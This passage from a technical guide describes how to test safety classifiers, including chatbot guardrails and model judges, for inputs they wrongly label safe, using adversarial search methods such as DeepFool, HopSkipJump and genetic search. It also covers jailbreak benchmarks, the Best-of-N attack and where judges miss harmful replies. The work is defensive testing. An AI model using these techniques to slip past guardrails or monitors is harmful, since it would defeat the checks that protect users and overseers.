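- Some of the figures conflict. The rows of one table add up to 1,545 prompts, and the share of harmful prompts that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through is 12.5% in one place and 51% in another.

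The results may also depend on how the test counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, between safe and unsafe, which Young does not explain. *RealGuard* (2026) scored a smaller Qwen3Guard model under a strict and a loose reading of its labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 81.1% under the strict reading and 78.8% under the loose one. *StepGuard* (2026) tried both readings of the middle label and reported whichever did better. The choice could matter more on Young's ambiguous prompts, where the middle label is probably more common.

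Two other models in Young's test sometimes answered the request instead of labelling it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The software around the guardrail determines whether such an output lets the request through, so a test report should count these cases separately.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication, but other tests have found similar gaps. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public detector's F1 score was perfect on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. The detector was built mainly to catch hidden instructions, while the unseen prompts were about harmful requests in general, so part of the drop may come from the difference in task. Young also notes that the drop could come from training on the public prompts, unfamiliar wording or a real difference in ability, and that the test cannot be used to distinguish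 these causes.

A classifier sometimes does poorly on the inputs that matter most. A guardrail adds little when the chatbot would have refused the request anyway, so *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) examined 105 harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, a guardrail without extra training caught 24% of these requests, compared with an average of 44% on 24 other sets of harmful prompts. At a threshold with 10% false alarms, it caught 68% of these requests and an average of 65% on the other sets. The weakness was therefore visible only at the stricter limit, which an operator with many harmless users is more likely to choose.

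The remedy is to report each important group separately, along with the number of unsafe inputs it contains. For example, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) builds a separate test set from real traffic for each of six new threats. Each group also needs enough inputs to establish a low error rate. Several of Young's groups had only ten prompts, which is too few even with a perfect score.

### Rare errors close to most inputs

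A classifier can have a very low error rate and still misclassify points close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Spheres*, on a task where the true label is always known. As in Jacobsen and colleagues' spheres example, the classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point is on. Here the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3.

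"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points to tell two concentric spheres apart. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on each sphere is at most about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

A directed search did find errors. It started from a random point and took a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss. It then rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stayed on the same sphere and kept its true label. The search repeated this up to 1,000 times and stopped at the first error. On the inner sphere, the errors were on average 0.18 from their starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

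A simpler network helps explain how random tests can miss such errors. After a rotation of the axes, it puts a point on the inner sphere when

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² < 1.

The network labels every point correctly if all 500 weights α lie between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, more than half of the weights fell outside this range, yet they found no errors on 20 million random test points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so weights that are too high and weights that are too low largely cancel out. A directed search can move the point towards the direction with the worst weight until that weight decides the label. When they trained the same network on 50 million points, every weight was in range and no errors remained.

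### The bound, step by step

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier mislabels, and n the number of dimensions. The proof has three steps.

1. Among all regions that cover a share μ of the sphere, the one with the greatest average distance from a random point is a cap, which is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. A limit for the cap therefore holds for error regions of any shape.
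2. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. With many dimensions, a single coordinate behaves almost like a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a share μ therefore begins at a height of z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ.
3. Most points have a height close to 0, so they are about z/√n away from the cap.

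The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about z/√n. If the error region covers one millionth of the sphere, z is 4.75. In 500 dimensions, √n is 22.4, so the limit is about 4.75/22.4 = 0.21.

| Share of the sphere in error | z | Greatest average distance in 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
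| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |

Making errors a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, raises this limit only from 0.21 to 0.27. But on a sphere in three dimensions, a single round patch covering a millionth of the surface is on average 1.33 from a random point. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs in 500 dimensions. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error they found was close to the theoretical limit.

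This limit may not hold for real data, because the proof assumes that the data vary equally in every direction. Real data usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so an error region can lie far out along one of them. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits by marking off the 1% of images farthest along the direction of greatest variation. The average distance to that region was 6.59, whereas an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

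For an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4%, the estimated distance to the nearest error was 5.0, although a better search might find closer errors. On these images, adversarial training can apparently push errors farther away without making them rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the bound alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice. The second step of the proof also requires many dimensions, so the bound is of little use for a classifier with two or three physical inputs.

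### Random noise against directed search

A tester might hope to find nearby errors by adding random noise to inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Sutton and colleagues proved that this is very inefficient when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the learned boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance ε, and the tester picks a random point within a larger distance δ of the input. The chance that this point lies across the boundary is at most

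½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

Suppose an input lies a distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and points are drawn at random from a ball of radius δ around it. In two dimensions, with δ five times ε, about 37% of the points fall across the boundary. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the fraction is at most about 3 in 10²⁸. Even with δ ten times ε, it is at most about 1 in 10 million. A search that moves straight towards the boundary needs to go only slightly farther than ε to cross it.

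Sutton and colleagues compared the two methods on image classifiers. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes in three sets of small images, and tested two ready-made networks on large photographs. They changed each correctly labelled image in the direction that most increased the loss, and recorded the smallest of 256 step sizes that caused an error. They then tried 2,000 random changes up to several times that size. The figures for the small images are medians over several pairs of classes.

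| Test images | Accuracy | Correct images that a directed change fooled | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Clothing | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| Large photographs, first network | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
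| Large photographs, second network | 66.5% | 97.1% | not tested | 1.4% |

Random changes fooled the network more often than the theorem would suggest. For the small photographs, 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the directed change should have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of fooling the network on a given image, but they succeeded on 41% of the images. One likely reason is that the real boundaries are curved. Another is that the directed search tried only one direction for each image and may have missed a shorter route to the boundary, in which case the random changes were larger relative to the true distance than assumed. Still, 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the directed change failed on at least 86% of the small images where the directed search had succeeded.

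Noise works better when there is no gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues also analysed a model in which two classes meet along a flat boundary. As the number of dimensions grows, typical inputs in this model stay close enough to the boundary that random changes keep flipping labels. Physical states often run continuously from safe to unsafe, as in the braking example, so noise can produce many flips near the boundary, though many of those flips will be correct.

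## Preparing a search: labels, distance and starting points

Random noise rarely finds the errors near an input with many dimensions, so testers use directed search. Before searching, the tester has to choose a source of true labels, how far the search may move from a known input, and which inputs to start from. These choices determine which errors the search can find and how many of its findings are real errors.

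### Choosing a label source

Every input a search creates is new, so it needs its own label. The label can come from a simulator, an exact solver, a panel of people or a model judge, which is a language model that labels texts under a written policy.

| Label source | Cost of a label | Main cause of error | Can it return "undecided"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Computing time, usually modest | Physics that differs from the real system | Only if the tester compares several runs or simulators |
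| Exact solver | Computing time, often long | A wrong model of the system | Yes, when it can prove neither label |
| Human panel | Highest | Unclear policy, too few readers | Yes, if the form offers it |
| Model judge | Low | Misleading wording and style | Only if the tester builds it in |

Different simulators can give different results for the same test. In Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, one lane-keeping system drove the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When the researchers searched with a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the other simulators. The share rose to 70% when they ran each road in two simulators and favoured roads that gave the same result in both. A failure in both simulators doesn't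 prove that a real car would fail, but a tester can label a test "undecided" when the results differ.

An exact solver can fail to decide whether a state is safe. Phan and colleagues' solver first tries to prove that the system cannot reach danger from a state and, if that fails, tries to prove that it can. If both attempts fail, the state is undecided. Phan and colleagues plan to count undecided states as unsafe, which is cautious when the labels are for training. In a search for false safe labels, however, this would count every undecided state that the classifier labels safe as a classifier error, so the tester should list these states separately.

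People are the natural choice to label text, but they are expensive. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 chatbot replies. Their agreement was 0.88 (1 is perfect) on whether a reply broke the policy, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819 replies.

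### What a small label error does to a search

Suppose a search checks 1,000 inputs that the classifier labels safe, and ten of them are actually unsafe. The label source labels all ten correctly, but it also labels 2% of the 990 safe inputs unsafe. This adds about 20 false findings (0.02 × 990 = 19.8) to the ten real ones. Only about a third of the findings are real, even though the label source is correct on 98% of the safe inputs.

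More generally, suppose that T of N inputs are unsafe. If the label source wrongly labels a share f of the safe inputs unsafe and a share m of the unsafe inputs safe, the expected number of findings is

R = (1 − m)T + f(N − T).

The label source wrongly labels a share m of the real errors as safe, so the search misses them. If m is 20%, the search misses two of the ten real errors, and rechecking the findings will not recover them. To estimate m, the tester also has to recheck some of the inputs that were labeled safe.

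Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that amounts to solving this equation for T:

T = (R − fN) / (1 − m − f).

With 29.8 findings, f = 0.02 and m = 0, this gives back the ten true errors. In practice, the tester must estimate f and m from a human-labelled sample. If the label source gets 4 of 200 safe inputs wrong, the estimate of f is 2%, but its 95% interval runs from 0.55% to 5.0%. The corrected total is about 24 true errors at the lower end and zero at the upper end. When errors are this rare, rechecking all 30 findings with a more reliable source is better than correcting the total.

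False findings become more likely when a search tries many variants of one input and stops at the first one labeled unsafe. If the label source mislabeled 2% of safe inputs as unsafe and its errors were independent, a search through 100 safe variants would produce a false finding 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

### How reliable model judges are

Researchers who attack chatbots often rely on a model judge to decide whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint from March 2026, compared such judges with people. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open chatbots, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. People then rated 6,642 replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442.)

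The researchers tested four published judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. One judge was 45% accurate on one chatbot's replies to plain requests and 58% accurate on another's. Changing the threshold didn't fix the low accuracy. On one chatbot's replies, the chance that a judge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

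The paper attributes the drop to differences between the replies used to validate the judges and those that attacks produce. Attacks can distort a reply's wording, each chatbot has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are hard to recognise. Adding more judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. When three of the four judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth usually was too.

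The near-chance accuracy applies only to a difficult subset of replies. People rated only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals and any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. But flagged replies are what a tester has to sort through after a search. By the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmless, so 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false positives. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it reports that higher ratings were rarer, which supports the counts.

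The Best-of-N attack shows the effect of stopping at the first alarm. It generates up to 10,000 replies to variants of a request and keeps the one a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Other judges mostly err by missing harmful replies. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight model judges the same 900 replies to label as refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish. The reference judge labelled 128 replies compliant, while a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none compliant. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were plain refusals. The small judge labelled 96 of those 128 replies evasive. The instructions associated evasion with fiction and role-play, and many of the attacks wrapped harmful content in those forms. The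 reference judge is also a model, but human raters found even more compliance than it did. Counting how often a judge uses each label can help detect this problem without further labelling, since a judge may be unable to recognise a category it never uses.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated evaluator missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people had identified, and 33% of those about biology, but it rarely raised false alarms. Maple and colleagues' panel of judges labelled 16.4% of unsafe replies safe and 37.9% of safe replies unsafe.

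Those last two rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. With these error rates, the judges would have labelled at least 37.9% of the replies to attacks unsafe even if every reply had been safe, but they labelled only 18.65% unsafe. Their error rate must therefore have been different on the replies that people had labelled. A tester should measure a judge's errors on inputs from the same search, and separately for each classifier under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also advises against sharing one set of calibration labels between models without a stated reason.

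### Measuring distance and setting limits

A search radius means little until the tester has chosen the units. In the braking example, a radius of 1 treats a change of 1 m/s as equal to a change of 1 m. But at 20 m/s, an extra 1 m/s lengthens the stopping distance by 4.1 m. If the tester recorded speed in km/h, the same radius would allow a speed change of only 0.28 m/s. To avoid this, the tester divides the change in each variable by a scale sᵢ:

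distance = √( Σ ((x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/sᵢ)² ).

The simplest scale is the variable's full range, but that is a poor guide to which changes occur in use. Measurement error is often a better choice. If the car's sensors are accurate to 0.5 m/s and 1 m, and those values are the scales, a radius of 1 covers roughly the differences that the sensors cannot detect. Another option is how much each variable can change before the classifier runs again.

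The search also needs limits that exclude impossible inputs. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, sampled random changes to images of handwritten digits. Without limits, every changed image had at least one pixel darker than black or brighter than white. When they discarded such images as they arose, they lost 98.5% of the samples and found 4,897 label flips in two hours on one network. When they moved out-of-range pixels to the nearest allowed value, they lost no samples and found 10,798 flips. However, the adjusted images are no longer an even sample, so the tester can't use their error rate to estimate the rate for the whole region.

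A search may need more than separate limits on each variable. In a power grid, generation has to match consumption plus losses, so an operating point can be impossible even when every generator is within its range. With text, a changed message has to remain meaningful, and numerical distance is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed because a single "not" can reverse it.

### Why one radius does not suit every sample

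At 10 m/s, a car 10.5 m from the obstacle is 0.5 m from the true boundary, so a search within a radius of 1 m can cross it. A car 30 m from the obstacle is 20 m from the boundary, far outside that radius.

How large the search radius can be depends on where the labels come from. If a simulator or solver can label every new input, the radius only limits the search area and can extend past the true boundary. If labeling new inputs is impractical, the search has to reuse the original sample's label, so the radius must be smaller than the sample's distance to the true boundary, which is usually unknown.

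Downing and Bultan's method uses known samples to estimate where the true label may change. It works in four steps:

1. Collect many samples that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Draw a ball of the same radius r around each one.
3. Search the balls for inputs where the classifier's label differs from that of the sample at the centre.
4. Discard any such input that lies within r of two samples with different true labels, because its own true label is uncertain.

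With larger radii, this removed 279 of 15,573 findings for one digit network, 342 of 12,098 for another and 184 of 5,158 for a network that classifies small photographs. Downing and Bultan call the removed findings false positives, but they didn't check the true labels, so some may have been real errors.

For a safety classifier, the method can discard the errors the tester needs to find. Take the car at 10 m/s again, with a known safe sample at 11 m, a known unsafe one at 7 m and a radius of 3 m. The two balls overlap between 8 m and 10 m. The false safe states lie between 7.5 m and 10 m, so the method ignores 80% of them. Without the unsafe sample, it would find no errors around the safe one, because it looks only for label flips. The method is therefore best suited to images and other inputs for which new labels are hard to obtain. A tester with a simulator should instead search the overlaps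 first.

### Choosing starting points

Safe samples that the classifier labels correctly but with a small margin are good starting points, because a small change may make them unsafe without changing the label. The classifier's score can be a misleading measure of that margin. A car at 15 m/s and 23 m has a score of 0.5, but the learned boundary matches the true one at that speed. A car at 10 m/s and 10.5 m has a score of 3, although it is 0.5 m from the true boundary and next to the widest part of the false safe strip. Ranking by score would put the first car ahead of the second, which is the more useful starting point. If the simulator reports how close a state came to danger, that is a better basis for ranking.

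The tester can also start from pairs of similar samples, one safe and one unsafe. If the classifier labels both correctly, its boundary and the true boundary both cross the line between them, and the tester can look for errors between the crossings. When unsafe samples are scarce, the tester can use the method of Phan and colleagues, who simulated their systems backwards from dangerous states to collect the states that lead to them.

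Past incidents and near misses can reveal errors that the classifier made with high confidence. The tester should check each case's recorded label before using the case, because the investigators may have had information that the classifier lacks.

A few samples should come from far inside the region that the classifier labels safe. The car that could not stop on a wet road, at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, has a score of 7.5, well above the threshold. A search that starts only from low scores could miss this kind of error. If these samples also lead to errors, the tester should widen the search and look for missing information or a shift in conditions.

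Starting points also affect the reported error rate. With the same judge, chatbot and attacks, Bin Safi found that 58.1% of replies to requests from one benchmark were not refusals, compared with 42.8% for another. Part of the gap came from differences in topic. Error rates from hand-picked starting points describe only those points and do not estimate the false safe rate.

### What to record

Another tester needs enough detail to rerun the search and to check its labels. The record should include:

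- the exact version of the classifier, its threshold and how it prepares its inputs;
- the label source's version and settings, its full instructions if it is a judge or a panel, and the rule for undecided cases;
- the label source's two error rates, the number of inputs behind each rate and how the tester chose them;
- the distance formula, scales, radius and limits;
- every starting input, where it came from and why the tester chose it;
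- the search method, random seeds, number of attempts and stopping rule;
- every input checked, with its score, both labels and any later correction, including inputs that revealed no error.

Individual labels matter because totals can hide changes in them. When Bin Safi ran the reference judge three times on the same 900 replies, its labels differed on 12.1% of them, but the share it called compliant stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. The tester should also settle the labelling rules before the search begins. In the same study, rulings made after the first round of labelling, together with a reconciliation of separate sessions, raised one judge's share of non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7% on the same replies.

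The record should also name any model that helped create the inputs. After their tests, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the chatbots they tested had helped write the attack prompts, which may have made it look weaker than it was. They keep the prompts private because publishing them would help attackers, but authorised reviewers can inspect them.

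## Searching near a sample when inputs are numbers

A search needs a label source, a distance measure and some starting points. When an input is a list of numbers, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, the search can move it by any small amount in any direction. Most of these methods come from research on image classifiers, where the usual aim is to change the label. A tester looking for false safe labels has a different aim and has to adapt each method.

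### The exact aim

The search looks for an input x that meets two conditions together:

s(x) > τ, so the classifier labels x "safe", and c(x) = "unsafe" according to the label source.

The image methods drop the second condition and count any label flip as a success. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an image that flips its label, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) does the same for classifiers that return only a label. As the braking example at 10 m/s showed, such a search can miss every false safe state when it starts from a safe state, because the false safe states lie between the starting state and the flip.

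Some label sources return a margin as well as a label. A braking simulator, for example, can report h(x), the distance left when the car stops, which is negative if the car would have hit the obstacle. The tester can then combine both conditions in one number:

G(x) = the smaller of s(x) − τ and −h(x).

Every x with G(x) > 0 is a false safe input, so the search can try to raise G step by step. In the braking example, h = d − v²/10, and the largest possible G is 1.25. G reaches this value, for example, at 20 m/s and 38.75 m, halfway between the learned boundary at 37.5 m and the true one at 40 m.

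### Bisection between a safe and an unsafe sample

Bisection needs only the classifier's labels and two samples that it labels differently.

1. Take a safe sample A and an unsafe sample B, both correctly labelled.
2. Run the classifier on the point halfway between them.
3. If the label is "safe", that point becomes the new A. If it is "unsafe", it becomes the new B.
4. Repeat until A and B are close enough.

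Each step halves the gap, so after k steps it is the original distance divided by 2ᵏ.

If A is the car at 20 m/s and 45 m, and B is the car at 24 m/s and 41 m, then every point on the line between them has the form (20 + t, 45 − t), with t between 0 and 4.

| Step | t | Speed, distance | Score | Classifier's label | Distance needed to stop | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start A | 0 | 20 m/s, 45 m | 7.5 | safe | 40.0 m | safe |
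| Start B | 4 | 24 m/s, 41 m | −16.5 | unsafe | 57.6 m | unsafe |
| 1 | 2 | 22 m/s, 43 m | −4.5 | unsafe | 48.4 m | unsafe |
| 2 | 1 | 21 m/s, 44 m | 1.5 | safe | 44.1 m | **unsafe** |
| 3 | 1.5 | 21.5 m/s, 43.5 m | −1.5 | unsafe | 46.2 m | unsafe |
| 4 | 1.25 | 21.25 m/s, 43.75 m | 0 | unsafe | 45.2 m | unsafe |
| 5 | 1.125 | 21.125 m/s, 43.875 m | 0.75 | safe | 44.6 m | **unsafe** |

We can check both crossings by algebra. We cross the true boundary when 45 − t = (20 + t)²/10, which simplifies to t² + 50t − 50 = 0 and gives t = 0.98. At these speeds the learned boundary is 5v − 62.5, so we cross it when 45 − t = 37.5 + 5t, which gives t = 1.25. The classifier wrongly labels every state between t = 0.98 and t = 1.25 as safe.

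A tester who records only the flip would report the state at t = 1.25, which the classifier correctly labels unsafe, and would miss the error. To find it, the tester sends the last point labelled safe, at t = 1.125, to the label source. A car in that state hits the obstacle at 2.7 m/s even if it brakes immediately. The tester then bisects between t = 0 and t = 1.125, using the label source instead of the classifier, to find the true boundary and the length of the stretch wrongly labelled safe. That stretch covers about 7% of the line, so a random point on the line has only about a 1 in 15 chance of falling in it.

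If the last point labelled safe is in fact safe, the tester should also check several earlier points, because the line may enter and leave an unsafe region before the label flips, as when a robot arm's path runs through a thin post. Bisection can also miss errors when the label changes more than once along the line, because it finds only one of the changes. Trying many pairs of samples reduces this risk. Once any other search has roughly located a flip, bisection is a good way to find the last point labelled safe before it.

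### The linearised step to the boundary

Bisection needs an unsafe sample to aim at. DeepFool needs only a starting point, but it also uses the classifier's score and its gradient, ∇s, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If the score were a perfectly straight slope, the shortest change that brings it to the threshold would be

r = −(s(x) − τ) ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖².

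Real classifiers' scores are not linear in the input, so DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The steps can end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to make sure the input crosses it.

For false safe labels, the tester should stop just short of the classifier's boundary instead. From 22 m/s and 55 m, the score is 7.5 and the gradient is (−5, 1), so the step is 7.5/26 × (5, −1) = (1.44, −0.29). With the usual factor of 1.02, the search ends at a state that the classifier correctly labels unsafe. With a factor of 0.98, it ends at 23.41 m/s and 54.72 m, which the classifier labels safe although the car needs 54.82 m to stop. The right factor depends on the gap between the true boundary and the classifier's. Here the true boundary is 96.6% of the way along the step, so a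 factor of 0.95 would have missed the error.

The step can also go well past the boundary. At 19 m/s and 45 m, the gradient is that of the middle of the learned boundary's three straight pieces, but the nearest part of the boundary is on the steepest piece. Counting 1 m/s and 1 m as equal, the step is 3.3 long, while the shortest route to the boundary is 2.5 long. The end point is so far inside the region labelled unsafe that a factor of 0.98 doesn't bring it back. Bisecting between the start and end points does bring it back, and the last point labelled safe is again an error.

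On image classifiers, DeepFool found much smaller changes than an earlier single-step method. For one large network that classifies photographs, the average change was 0.19% of the image's overall magnitude, compared with 4.7% for the earlier method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool takes the step that looks best each time and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

### Projected gradient steps

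A projected gradient search takes many small steps and keeps each one within the limits set for the search:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α g(xₖ)/‖g(xₖ)‖ ).

Here g is the gradient of the quantity being increased, α is the step length, and Π moves any point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it.

The choice of g depends on whether the search starts from a safe or an unsafe sample. If the sample is unsafe and the classifier labels it correctly, the tester can use g = ∇s to raise the score until the label becomes "safe". If the true label is still unsafe at that point, the search has found a false safe input. If the starting sample is safe, the true label has to change while the classifier's label stays the same, so changing the score is not enough. When the simulator reports the margin h and its gradient, the tester can use g = −∇h and reject any step that would take the score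 to the threshold or below. Many simulators don't supply a gradient. The tester can estimate it by changing one variable at a time, but with ten variables this takes ten extra simulator runs for every step.

The step length matters because the regions where a classifier wrongly outputs "safe" can be thin. Suppose the search starts at 24 m/s and 41 m and raises the score. The classifier's label becomes "safe" after a change of 3.24, but the true label becomes safe only after 3.65. A search with steps of length 1 goes from 3 to 4, where the state is safe, and misses the error. Steps of length 0.5 find it at 3.5, where the car is travelling at 20.57 m/s and needs 42.30 m to stop but has only 41.69 m. Bisecting between 3 and 4 would also have found the error.

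A gradient search can fail even when errors are close. If the score is nearly flat around the starting point, its gradient gives little information about where the boundary is. In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) created this condition on purpose by training networks to respond less to random changes around each training sample. They expected this to bring the gradients near those samples close to zero, which hinders gradient searches. Flattening the gradients doesn't by itself move the errors farther away, so they added a second term to the training loss that pushes the boundary away from the samples. When a gradient search finds nothing, the tester should try a method that doesn't use gradients before concluding that there are no errors nearby.

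### Walking along the boundary from labels alone

Sometimes a tester can see a classifier's label but not its score, for instance when a supplier provides the classifier as a sealed product. *Boundary Attack*, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only labels. It starts from an input that is far from the original sample and has a different label, then tries random steps that bring the input closer to the original. It keeps a step only if the input's label stays the same, and it adjusts the step size as it goes. The input therefore moves along the decision boundary towards the original sample.

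The discarded steps waste queries, and HopSkipJump uses them. A random step that lands on the wrong side still shows where the boundary is. Each round has four steps:

1. Bisect between the original sample x* and the current point, and keep the end with the changed label. This end, x, lies almost on the boundary.
2. Try B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, at a small distance δ from x. Record φᵢ = 1 if the label at x + δuᵢ is the changed one, and φᵢ = −1 if it is not.
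3. Estimate the direction that leads straight across the boundary as the sum of (φᵢ − φ̄)uᵢ divided by B − 1, where φ̄ is the average of the φᵢ.
4. Move x in that direction by ‖x − x*‖/√t in round t, and halve the move until the new point has the changed label.

Step 4 moves the point away from the boundary, but at a better angle to x*, so the next bisection ends closer to x*. The distance δ must be much larger than the bisection error. Otherwise nearly all the random points land on the same side of the boundary and give no information about its direction. Chen and colleagues start with 100 random directions and use more in later rounds.

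On a network that classifies small photographs, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 for HopSkipJump and 0.27 for Boundary Attack. On large photographs, HopSkipJump was still improving after 25,000 queries. It can also settle on a point that is closer to the original than its neighbours but not the closest overall. *ADBA* (2024) reports needing fewer queries than four earlier methods on six large image networks. It compares pairs of directions using an approximate position of the boundary, which saves the queries needed to locate it exactly in each direction.

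For a safety classifier, the original sample should be truly unsafe. The walk then keeps only points labelled "safe" and moves them as close as possible to this known unsafe state, where a false safe label is most likely. In the braking example, the nearest state to 24 m/s and 41 m that is labelled safe is just beside 20.83 m/s and 41.63 m. The car needs 43.38 m to stop there, so the label is false. The label source has to check only the walk's final point.

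If the end of the walk is truly safe, or only safe starting samples are available, the tester can check at each query whether the classifier labels the point safe and the label source labels it unsafe, instead of checking whether the classifier's label has changed. Every point the walk keeps is then a real error, and the walk searches for the error closest to the original. This method needs a known false safe input to start from and a call to the label source for every query that the classifier labels safe. If the label source is a simulator that takes five minutes per run, 1,000 calls take about three and a half days.

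### Randomised local search

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) uses the structure of a common type of network, in which each unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. The network is therefore made of flat pieces, like the learned boundary in the braking example. Within one piece, a standard optimisation method can find the smallest change that flips the label. Solving the problem in every piece would give the exact answer, but a large network has too many pieces to do this.

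Their search samples the pieces instead:

1. Find a training sample with a different label that is close to the original, and bisect to bring it closer.
2. Pick a random point near the best flip found so far. Most picks are very close to it, and 80% are on the side facing the original sample.
3. Find the smallest change that flips the label within the piece containing that point.
4. If this change is smaller than the best so far, keep it. Return to step 2 until the search has tried 400 or 500 pieces.

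Croce and colleagues compared this method with DeepFool and projected gradient search on three networks that read handwritten digits. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one on changes limited in overall size and the other on changes limited at each pixel. The table shows the share of 500 test images that each network still labelled correctly when each search could make changes of overall size up to 2.0. A lower figure means the search found more errors.

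| How the network was trained | DeepFool | Projected gradient, 1 start | Projected gradient, 10,000 starts | Randomised local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.8% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, limit on overall size | 79.0% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Adversarial, limit for each pixel | 91.8% | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |

A tester who used only DeepFool on the third network would have concluded that more than 90% of images were safe from changes of this size, when at least 97% were not. Even with 10,000 restarts, the gradient search missed about half of the errors. On the second network, the gradient search with many starts did slightly better than the randomised search. No method was best everywhere, so a tester should run at least two that work in different ways. The lowest figure in each row is only the best result of a search, and an exact solver is needed to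 show how many errors remain.

The randomised search needs all of the network's weights and works only for piecewise-linear networks. Like DeepFool, it looks for label flips, so the tester should start it from unsafe samples or check the last point labelled safe before each flip.

### Genetic search

A genetic search treats the classifier and the simulator as sealed boxes and needs only a number that says how good each candidate is, called its fitness. It works in generations:

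1. Create a set of candidate inputs, called the population, at random or from known samples.
2. Compute the fitness of each candidate.
3. Choose parents, with a better chance for fitter candidates.
4. Make new candidates by taking some values from one parent and some from the other.
5. Change a few values at random, and return to step 2 with the new population.

G is a suitable fitness function for finding false safe labels. Suppose one parent is the car at 21 m/s and 46 m, and the other is the car at 18 m/s and 43 m. The classifier correctly labels both states safe, so G is negative for both. A candidate with the first parent's speed and the second parent's distance is at 21 m/s and 43 m. Its score is 0.5, so the classifier labels it safe, but the car needs 44.1 m to stop. Its G is 0.5, so it is likely to become a parent in the next generation.

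Genetic search can handle variables that have no gradient, such as the weather or the type of road, and it can jump between distant regions. But it usually needs many simulator runs, and its population can become so uniform that the search stops finding anything new. Developers also use genetic search to produce new training samples when they repair a classifier.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the tester can see of the classifier and how many calls to the label source are affordable.

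| Method | What the tester needs from the classifier | Calls to the label source | Good use |
|---|---|---|---|
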